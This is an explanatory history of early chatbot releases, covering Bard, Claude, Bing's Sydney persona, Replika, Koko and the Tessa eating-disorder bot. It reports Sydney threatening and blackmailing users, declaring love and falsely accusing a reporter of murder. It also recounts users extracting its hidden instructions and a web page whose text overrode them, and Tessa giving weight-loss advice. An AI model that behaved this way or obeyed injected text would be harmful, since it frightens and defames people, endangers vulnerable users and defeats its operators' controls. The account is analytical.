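| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to four workers | Individual and group sessions available at any time |

At 250 passages a shift, a worker had just over two minutes for each one, and some were longer than 1,000 words. Sama's lower figure would allow nearly eight minutes. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this rate also had to cover its buildings, equipment, benefits and supervisors. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

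All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Richard Mathenge, another of the labellers, later told TIME, "We were dealing with serious trauma." The evidence on pay is good, because it rests on documents and Sama's own figures overlap with it. It is much less clear how many of the three dozen workers suffered lasting harm. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

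Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked it to collect images for a separate pilot project and then added illegal categories to the request. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Workers told Perrigo that managers had given them another reason, a TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to jobs without the bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

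People had to read harmful text before a program could learn to recognise it, so delaying ChatGPT to improve its filter would not have spared these workers and might have required more labelling. The companies could have made the work less damaging by assigning fewer passages per shift, paying more and providing counselling that the workers found useful. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, so these changes would have been cheap for a company that was discussing a $10 billion investment from Microsoft by the time of Perrigo's report.

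### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google had let the public try its language models only in narrow demonstrations. By December 2022, its senior leaders had declared a "code red" over competition from ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. The employees said Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment".

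Google scored each product in several categories to judge whether it was ready for release. That December Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles and told them that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough, rather than 99%. It isn't clear what a given score meant for users.

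Google announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023. Halpern (2023), writing in The New Yorker, used it as an example of hallucination because it had invented information about the James Webb telescope. In February, a Google employee wrote on an internal message board, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. Employees who tested Bard shortly before its release called it "cringe-worthy" and "a pathological liar". One found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

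In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in research, product and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

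The two accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready and Google released it after hearing their objections. It is harder to judge from those objections how dangerous Bard was to users, because employees picked striking examples and nobody reported how often Bard gave life-threatening advice or whether ChatGPT did better on the same questions. Some people at Google thought that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

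In *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*, Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, mocked Google's use of the label "experimental". She noted that the chat platform Discord had used the same word for a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. She compared the label to a talisman and wondered whether it would protect companies from legal liability. She also imagined scientists releasing cloned mammoths into city neighbourhoods to gather public feedback, arguing that tests in zoos would be incomplete.

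Google called Bard an experiment, which warned people to expect mistakes. But an experiment also needs a result that would make the experimenter stop, and Google lacked one. According to accounts of Bard's release, Google responded to reviewers' finding that it was not ready by adding more safeguards and a disclaimer.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, the company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead. It said it was generally reluctant to publish work that might speed up progress in AI capabilities, but had now begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller.

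Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter in a podcast that NDTV reported on in 2026. He said the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company released a chatbot, he considered the race begun and felt free to release Claude. "Probably the world gained a few months," he said, adding that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

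The later account is favorable to Anthropic because it presents a weak position in the consumer market as a sign of restraint. But the company had already explained its decision in similar terms in March 2023, before anyone knew how the market would turn out. The estimate of a few months is harder to support because it depends on rivals reacting to Claude roughly as they did to ChatGPT. Anthropic was much less well known and might have attracted less attention.

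Some readers doubted that keeping Claude private had slowed anyone down. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a copy of the post on the discussion site LessWrong, guessed that OpenAI had built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave this only about a 30% chance of being true and offered no evidence. If it were true, Anthropic would have added to the pressure on OpenAI without releasing anything.

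### Did ChatGPT make rivals release sooner?

Measuring how much ChatGPT sped up its rivals would require knowing when they would have released their chatbots without it. Neither Google nor Anthropic said that it had moved its release forward from a specific later date.

The case is strongest for Google, which had long kept its capable chatbot LaMDA from open-ended public use but opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard's release could have been the next step after the small demonstrations of August 2022, and some employees had already wanted earlier releases so that public feedback could improve the products. But a gradual plan doesn't explain why Gennai proposed lower thresholds in the same month as the "code red". Bloomberg also reports that Google's engineers had previously struggled to get access to the company's most advanced models. The evidence that ChatGPT made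 Google accept more risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that it brought Bard forward by any particular number of months.

Anthropic's account is more direct evidence on timing, because the company says it waited for someone else to go first. But it also says it would have released Claude once any comparable system was public, so a different chatbot could have had the same effect. The claim is weaker for Microsoft, which was already testing its Sydney chatbot in India before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft was also OpenAI's partner and was putting OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, so ChatGPT's release is unlikely to have caught it by surprise.

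Competition had also begun before ChatGPT. Meta had opened BlenderBot 3 and Galactica to the public, Character.AI had a beta, and some of ChatGPT's developers were afraid of being beaten to market. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in response to this competition, or to the expectation of it, and other companies then rushed to match the product.

ChatGPT's release mostly showed how many people wanted to use a chatbot. GPT-3.5 had finished training in early 2022, and Google and Anthropic already had their own conversational models, so they had less to learn from the release about what the technology could do. OpenAI discovered the scale of demand at the same time as they did. Its staff had weighed the risk that a competitor would launch first, but the team expected tens of thousands of users and had little reason to ask what competitors would do if there were a hundred million.

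## Bing Chat and its Sydney persona (2022 to 2023)

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that could search the web. Over the next ten days, the chatbot threatened several users, insisted to another that the year was 2022, and declared its love for a newspaper columnist. It often called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for the project. People came to use the name for its persona, the consistent character that a chatbot appears to have in conversation. In November 2022, at least one user in India had already complained about a chatbot with the same name and much the same manner.

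### The complaint from India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Other replies in the post called the robot "a human enemy" and claimed that Sydney's creator was busy with a secret mission to save the world.

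Mollman could not confirm that these replies were genuine, and Microsoft didn't comment on them. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI, first thought the post was a hoax, then decided it was real. The best reason to agree with him is that Gupta's post is nearly three months older than the famous conversations it resembles, so it can't be an imitation of them. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

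One complaint can't show how often the chatbot behaved like this. But companies run field trials to collect such complaints, and no public evidence suggests that this one reached the people building Bing. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic, who spotted the post in February, said the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on.

### From 7 to 17 February

Unlike ChatGPT, Bing Chat had a staged release. People joined a waitlist and signed in with a Microsoft account. But the stages were large: within a week Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries, and it soon had a million of them.

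Some of the mistakes were in Microsoft's launch demonstration. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reported that Dmitri Brereton, a developer, had checked the demonstration and published his findings on 13 February. The chatbot had criticised a vacuum cleaner for being noisy, but the sources it linked to contained no such criticism. Its summary of the clothing company Gap's financial report gave an operating margin of 5.9%, a figure that was not in the report. The errors looked plausible enough that Microsoft's staff had apparently missed them while preparing the event.

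On 8 February Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to disclose its metaprompt, or system prompt. The instructions called the model Sydney, described it as the chat mode of Bing search and included a rule against disclosing that name. Marvin von Hagen obtained the same text the next day and posted it on Twitter. The match made it likely that the instructions were real, because invented ones would probably have differed between the two conversations. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that they were genuine.

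By 13 February users were sharing many odd conversations. In one, a user had asked where the second Avatar film was showing nearby. The chatbot answered that it was February 2022 and the film would not come out until December. When the user pointed out that his phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus. It also told him, "You have not been a good user". Yet when people asked Bing only for the date, it gave the right one. The Decoder reported that in other conversations the chatbot demanded an apology, begged a user not to leave, or repeated "I am. I am not." over and over.

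The same day, a user reported that the chatbot turned hostile when he had it read an Ars Technica article about the leaked instructions. Ars Technica tried this and got the same behaviour. This is one of the better-documented cases, because most others rest on a single person's screenshots.

On 14 February von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet about the metaprompt and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added, "my rules are more important than not harming you". It threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar more directly, in a message that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". On 15 February the chatbot told Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge, that it had spied on one of its developers at Microsoft, fallen in love with him and murdered him.

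Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, had written on 9 February about the mistakes of the new AI search engines. When he tested Bing, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its errors. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), it then called him ugly, short and overweight, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and accused him of involvement in a 1990s murder. O'Brien knew roughly how the software worked but still found the exchange deeply unsettling.

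The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, who talked to the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it would like to be human, told Roose it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife. When Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then wrote, "I just want to love you". Roose said he couldn't sleep that night. The Times put the story on its front page, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the conversation when he argued for regulation before the US Senate that July.

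Bing Chat could not have carried out its threats, because it could only search the web and write text. The harm to these users was mostly shock. The accusation against O'Brien was potentially more serious, since a false claim of murder can damage someone if other people believe it.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations with the chatbot to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. The chatbot also began ending conversations when people asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

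### What went into the model

According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product from April, software sent four things to OpenAI's GPT-4 each time a user wrote something: the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. GPT-4 then wrote a reply that was a likely continuation of all this text together. If $m$ stands for the metaprompt, $h_t$ for the conversation before turn $t$, $s_t$ for the search results and $x_t$ for the user's new prompt, the model drew its reply $y_t$ from the distribution

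$$P(y_t \mid m, h_t, s_t, x_t)$$

and the software added both the prompt and the reply to the conversation:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, x_t, y_t)$$

The chatbot's own words therefore became part of its next input. If it wrote something slightly hostile by chance, GPT-4 then had to continue a text in which one speaker was already hostile, and in most writing such a speaker doesn't suddenly become polite. The user had probably answered with surprise or annoyance, which made a quarrel even more likely. A declaration of love would persist in the same way. This may be why Roose's question about a rake changed the subject only briefly, because it was a few words at the end of a very long and emotional text.

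The metaprompt was supposed to prevent this, but it stayed the same length while the conversation grew. If a hypothetical metaprompt had 1,000 words and each turn added 200, the metaprompt would make up only a quarter of the total text after 15 turns. That share is only a rough guide to the metaprompt's influence, because a model doesn't weigh text simply by length.

The metaprompt may also have contributed to the persona. It gave the chatbot a secret name and forbade it to reveal the name, which reads rather like the opening of a story. Once users learned the name and asked about it, GPT-4 was continuing a text about a character whose secret had been discovered.

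Bing Chat could find news stories about itself through web search within days or hours of their publication. ChatGPT couldn't search the web at the time, so stories about its errors had no effect on its answers until OpenAI retrained it. In von Hagen's case, the model's input included a set of confidential rules and a tweet showing that the user had published them. An accusation was a fairly natural continuation of that text, and the chatbot could produce one without any memory of what von Hagen had done.

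Each new report of Bing's strange behaviour also became something its later searches could find. When a user asked about that behaviour, Bing could retrieve articles that described it and quoted it at length, and GPT-4 would then continue from that text. Nothing in the input reliably distinguished facts about the world from a script for the chatbot to follow.

The error in the Avatar argument probably came from GPT-4's training text. Most of that text was written before 2022, so it usually described a film due in December 2022 as upcoming. After the first wrong answer, the conversation contained a claim that the year was 2022, which Bing Chat defended in its later replies. Search results with the correct date would have helped only if the model had given them more weight than its own earlier statements.

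### Explaining Sydney

About a week after the launch, Microsoft reported in a post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft later named this "conversational drift". It explained that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

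Microsoft had the conversation records, so it was well placed to notice the effect of length. It never published the rates of bad replies after five, 15 and 50 turns, which would settle the matter. Reports of hostile replies became rarer after Microsoft introduced the caps on 17 February, but around the same time it also changed the metaprompt, instructing the model to end a conversation if it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Either change could have caused the decline, which weakens the caps as evidence for the effect of length.

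Bad replies clearly didn't require a long conversation. The chatbot threatened von Hagen after he asked it a question about himself, and the quarrel over what year it was began with a question about cinema listings. Confusion about which question to answer doesn't explain these cases well either, since the replies were offensive or wrong but entirely on topic.

Copying the user's tone fits the way language models work, and it probably explains part of what happened to people who pressed the chatbot about its feelings. Microsoft said this took "a lot of prompting" and that most people would therefore never see it. But a user looking for a cinema hadn't set a hostile tone, and Roose's question about rakes was ordinary. The explanation works better if the model was matching the whole input, including its own earlier replies and any web pages it had found. In its post, Microsoft mentions only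 the tone of users' requests, which puts more responsibility on users than the evidence supports.

Some outside observers suspected that Microsoft's version of GPT-4 had received less safety training than ChatGPT, or a different kind. The evidence is circumstantial. ChatGPT had far more users and did not become known for threatening them. Microsoft also launched Bing a month before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name, so it was using an earlier version. But ChatGPT also had a different model, no search results and different hidden instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. When Microsoft described how Bing worked, it did not say how much RLHF its version had received. Testing this explanation would require running both models with the same hidden instructions and search results, and nobody has published such a test.

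Sydney may also have been role-playing. GPT-4's training text presumably included many stories about machines that turn on their makers, as well as dramatic breakup messages. A prompt about hidden rules or secret feelings could lead the model to continue in that style. Sydney's claims often resemble fiction, with elements such as a creator on a secret mission, a murdered developer, and a machine that wants to be human. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told WHYY that the model seemed to have drawn on some dark corners of the internet, but noted that outsiders couldn't see the training data.

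Role-play is a limited explanation because it fits almost any output, since everything a language model writes comes from its training text in some way. It can explain what Sydney said, but not why Microsoft's earlier tests failed to prevent it or why ChatGPT rarely produced the same character.

These explanations are compatible, and the real cause was probably a mixture. The best-supported explanation is that the text in the input shaped the behaviour, because Ars Technica could reproduce the hostility by having the chatbot read a particular article. Microsoft's records provide some evidence that conversation length contributed. It is also reasonable to suspect weaker safety training.

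### Easing the limits

In the first-week post, Microsoft also reported that 71% of ratings on the chatbot's answers were positive. It did not say how many people had rated an answer, and most users of BlenderBot 3 had never given feedback. The figure also covers answers to searches, so it could be accurate and still not show how the chatbot behaved after an hour of conversation.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, described the disturbing conversations as "literally a handful of examples" among about a million testers. He was counting known cases, and many users who receive a strange reply don't tell a journalist. Microsoft's data on conversation length suggest that more people were at risk. When it introduced the caps, the company said that most users ended a session before the fifth message and that only about 1% had conversations of more than 50 messages, according to The Decoder.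 One per cent of a million testers is 10,000 people, all of whom had gone well past the length at which Microsoft had noticed drift, though most may have had no trouble.

Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, a third of that length. The limit also affected people who wanted to plan a holiday or work through a problem, and Microsoft soon raised it to six turns and added a counter showing how many were left. It eventually allowed 30. By then the company had made other changes, so the higher limit does not show that long conversations had been harmless earlier.

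Microsoft also let users choose a tone. "Precise" gave short answers that stayed close to the search results, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" was in between. In the same update, Microsoft said it had changed some behaviours that made replies seem defensive or restricted them unnecessarily. Apparently the emergency instructions had been too strict. BlenderBot's developers found a similar problem when their model learned to change the subject in almost every conversation.

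Many users disliked the restricted version. Some called it useless, and others said that Microsoft had "lobotomised" Sydney, which a few of them believed to be sentient. Their complaints were partly practical, because a chatbot that ends the conversation during a disagreement isn't much help, but people also missed a character they had enjoyed talking to. In the first week, Microsoft had written that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment" and that it hadn't fully envisioned this. That is a little surprising, because Microsoft had already developed the Chinese social chatbot XiaoIce.

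One user, Cristiano Giardina, built a website called Bring Sydney Back, whose text brought out the old persona when Bing read it. The site worked after the February 2023 restrictions, so Microsoft had made Sydney harder to reach without removing it from the model. The site also confirmed that text on a web page could override the metaprompt. In February 2024, users again got threatening replies from the chatbot, which Microsoft had renamed Copilot. Microsoft said that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody would see such replies in normal use. That August, Microsoft removed the Creative setting, through which people could still reach the older model.

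### What Microsoft had tested

Microsoft gave its fullest account of the testing in April 2023. Its staff had started examining GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and they worked with OpenAI to red-team the model without any added safeguards. Before the preview, a multidisciplinary team then red-teamed the complete Bing product over many rounds, while other testers looked for faults without trying to attack it. This was much more testing than the two weeks of hurried checks before ChatGPT's release.

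Microsoft also built a system to measure how common the failures were. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content. A second chatbot played the user and followed these templates in conversation with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results, using guidelines that Microsoft had adjusted until the model's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. The company could repeat the procedure whenever it changed the product.

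The method is useful for checking whether a change has made a known problem better or worse, but someone has to think of the problem before writing the template. Microsoft said it measured attempts to bypass the safeguards, harmful content and unsupported statements. A chatbot that tells a married man he doesn't love his wife would not obviously count as any of these, unless a reviewer had been told to look for it. Microsoft did not say how much of the system was running before the launch or how long the simulated conversations were.

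Microsoft wrote that it learned about drift during the preview. Mehdi told WHYY that the company hadn't expected people to spend hours in conversations that became personal. He did not regret the release and argued that a laboratory can reveal only so much. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, went further, telling Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

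Scott's claim is hard to accept as stated. Microsoft could have run a laboratory test by paying a few dozen people to talk to the chatbot for two hours each, which would have covered the sort of conversation it had overlooked. Scott was largely right about the threats that depended on news coverage, which such a test might have missed because there was no coverage for Bing to read before the launch. But the Indian trial was already a test outside the laboratory, and if Gupta's post is genuine, it had turned up the hostile persona in November. Microsoft's account of how it identified harms before the release doesn't mention India. Roulston, a company spokesperson, said only that what Microsoft had learned there helped inform its work on the new Bing.

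Narayanan accepted that no company can anticipate every conversation, and that a company that tries to may lose to its competitors. He still thought Microsoft had not released the chatbot responsibly, given how many people it would reach.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before their release. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman about the company's treatment of whistleblowers, in a letter that The Verge (2024) first reported. They wrote that GPT-4 had been part of a test of the new Bing in India in 2022, before the board approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

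The letter's only evidence is press reports. Microsoft's reversal is more convincing, since the company had nothing to gain from it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's directors hadn't known about the test either, and that it contributed to their decision in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who returned within days.

It remains unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The timing fits, but in February 2023 Roulston described the Sydney of the Indian tests as a feature "based on earlier models". The two companies had been red teaming GPT-4 since the summer, so it had received some scrutiny despite the missing approval. The red teams overlooked Sydney, and a review by the board might well have done so too. The review could have helped more by making someone responsible for following the trial and reading the complaints.

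More about OpenAI's internal reviews came out in May 2026, when a court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

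On 7 May the jury heard from Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said the company had become less focused on research and more on products. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that none was required.

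GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, a year after the Indian test, so this allegation concerns a different decision. It makes the account of the Indian test more believable, because it suggests that the board's role was in dispute more than once, but it can't confirm that account. The witnesses were also appearing for one side of a bitter case. The jury rejected Musk's claims later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether anyone should have reviewed the model before Microsoft tried it on users in India.

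### Sydney in later models

Newspapers and users had published long extracts from the chatbot's conversations, and developers train language models on text from the web, so later models could learn what Sydney was like. On 2 August 2024 the Twitter user xlr8harder showed Meta's Llama 3.1 producing a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's style.

This was the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which Meta had trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Such a model will take on almost any character that its input suggests, so a hostile persona alone would be weak evidence that it had learned about Sydney. The rant about Roose is better evidence, because a model could not have learned to connect him with Sydney from stories about rogue computers written before 2023. Unless the prompt supplied the connection, it must have come from text about the events of February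 2023. The demonstration can't show whether Llama learned it from the transcripts or from the many articles that quoted them.

Roose wrote that several chatbots described him in unfriendly terms, and he suspected that they had learned from coverage of his conversation to treat him as a threat to AI. His case is less clear than the Llama example because the unflattering answers could also have come from search results or ordinary criticism of his work. He tried to improve how the models described him, and addressed them with the message "I come in peace".

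## Companion and counselling chatbots (2023)

In February 2023, while some Bing users complained that Microsoft had taken Sydney away, users of the Replika app were grieving over a change to a character many of them paid for. Replika is a companion chatbot, which its maker offers as a friend, partner or confidant. People turned to Replika and several other chatbots of the period for affection or help with their mental health, so a bad reply or a sudden change could do them more harm than it could do to most Bing users, who were looking something up.

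### Replika

Luka, an American company, launched Replika in 2017 and marketed it as "The AI companion who cares". It had about 2.5 million active users, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Basic conversation was free. A $19.99 monthly subscription let users make the companion their partner or spouse and included erotic role-play. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

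In early February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. In response, Luka added age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had returned their users' advances now answered, "let's change the subject". People on Reddit wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and the moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version.

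Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues collected 12,793 posts written on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the mood of each post, and a list of phrases such as "I feel alone" to find posts about mental health.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
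| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts about mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, though it still amounted to only 63 posts. Negative posts did not rise in the same way in early 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the increase. The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad, and found that 65 plainly expressed sadness and 60 blamed the changes to Replika. The distress was therefore real, but upset people are more likely to post, and the forums can't show how many of the 2.5 million users felt this way or became ill. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of the study cannot establish cause.

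They also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different updates, then asked them how much they would mourn, on a scale of 0 to 100. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold averaged 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The average was 39 among those who imagined that their companion had turned cold but the company offered to restore the old one. In a further experiment, users who imagined a more capable companion that was in love with over 600 other people averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change. Random assignment means that the imagined updates caused these differences, but people may misjudge how they would react to a real one.

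Two surveys help explain the reaction. In one, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. In the other, 120 users expected to mourn their companion more than any other product they used but less than a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika's online communities, with help from the company's chief executive for the second, so they were probably unusually devoted users.

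Luka's decision was a safety measure, and it hurt adults whom the Italian order had not been trying to protect. The company could have warned them and offered the old version from the beginning. (OpenAI met a similar reaction when it withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025.)

In May 2025 the Garante (2025) announced a €5 million fine against Luka. It found that on 2 February 2023 Luka had no way to check users' ages, either at registration or later, although the company claimed to exclude minors. It also found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data, and that the age checks added since were deficient in several respects. Luka appealed, and the Garante opened a second inquiry, into how the company had trained its model.

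### Koko

Koko, a non-profit, runs a service where people with emotional troubles exchange short, anonymous messages of support. Most of its users are adolescents, according to a New Scientist report in the AI Incident Database. For a few days in October 2022, Koko let people generate draft replies with GPT-3 and then edit, send or reject them. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 messages written with GPT-3's help.

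Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the trial on Twitter on 6 January 2023. Recipients had rated the assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved, to well under a minute. But Koko had ended the trial, and Morris wrote, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

Many readers thought this meant Koko had deceived people seeking help. Morris replied that they had misunderstood him. He told Gizmodo, for *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He explained in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that each assisted message had carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot", and that Koko had introduced users to its bot when they joined.

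If Morris's account is right, Koko made some disclosure, but the note was a poor basis for consent. The same bot guided users through the service with multiple-choice questions and passed on their messages, so users could easily read the note without realising that a language model had drafted the sympathetic message. Koko also promised in its welcome text to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

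Morris argued that a university would have classed the trial as exempt from the usual consent rules, because Koko collected no identifying information and didn't plan to publish a study. No ethics board had approved it. Edwards first reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that American law generally required informed consent for such research, then corrected this because the rule covers only federal research projects. The critics' case was therefore mainly ethical. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone departing from standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, especially to people in a vulnerable state. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reported that the medical ethicist Art Caplan thought Koko's approach was an ideal way to set back the use of AI in mental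 health.

None of these reports describes anyone being harmed by an assisted message. The evidence of benefit is also limited. Helpers decided when to use GPT-3 and which drafts to send, so they may have used it for easier cases and discarded its worst drafts. A high rating shows that someone liked a message when they read it, not that they felt better a week later. After the criticism, Morris said Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss ethics review for future work.

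### How generated text got into Tessa

At Koko, a person saw each draft before sending it. Tessa, a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, replied to users directly. Researchers had built it with NEDA's funding to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, told Michigan Public that they knew AI was not ready for these users and had written every reply in advance (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). Such a chatbot can't compose new replies, though it can still pick the wrong one. The researchers tested this scripted version.

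NEDA had made Tessa available since February 2022, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and the company Cass operated it. During 2022, Cass upgraded its systems and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to write new replies. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, who ran NEDA, said Cass had never told the charity about it and NEDA would not have approved. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general without mentioning this one.

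NEDA had some warning. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity sent it screenshots in which Tessa divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Rauws said this text came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA reported another unsuitable answer early in 2023, this time from the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

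On 31 March Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline and move towards "AI-assisted technology", namely Tessa. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year. Thompson later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could provide the same human connection.

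In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her weight-loss advice, which can make these disorders worse. She sent NEDA screenshots, and less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, the charity took Tessa down.

TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that NEDA at one point blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's conversation, which began with a very ordinary question. Gizmodo reported that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, had received similar advice, so the failure was easy to reproduce. Nobody outside NEDA and Cass could tell how many of Tessa's roughly 2,500 users had received such replies, and no report established that anyone became ill as a result.

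The researchers' tests could not have revealed the problem, because the version of Tessa they tested didn't have it. Cass then changed what Tessa could say but kept the tested version's name and reputation. Testing Tessa again after the upgrade, with questions as simple as Maxwell's, would probably have revealed the problem.

### Snapchat's My AI

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, first considered adding a generative chatbot in January 2023. It opened the chatbot, My AI, to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all British users on 19 April, according to *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator.

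My AI runs on OpenAI's technology. When a user writes a message, Snap sends it to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user is under 18, the user's city if they have shared their location, and Snap's own instructions. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and shows an error message if the reply contains one. For certain subjects, it sends vetted information and self-help resources instead.

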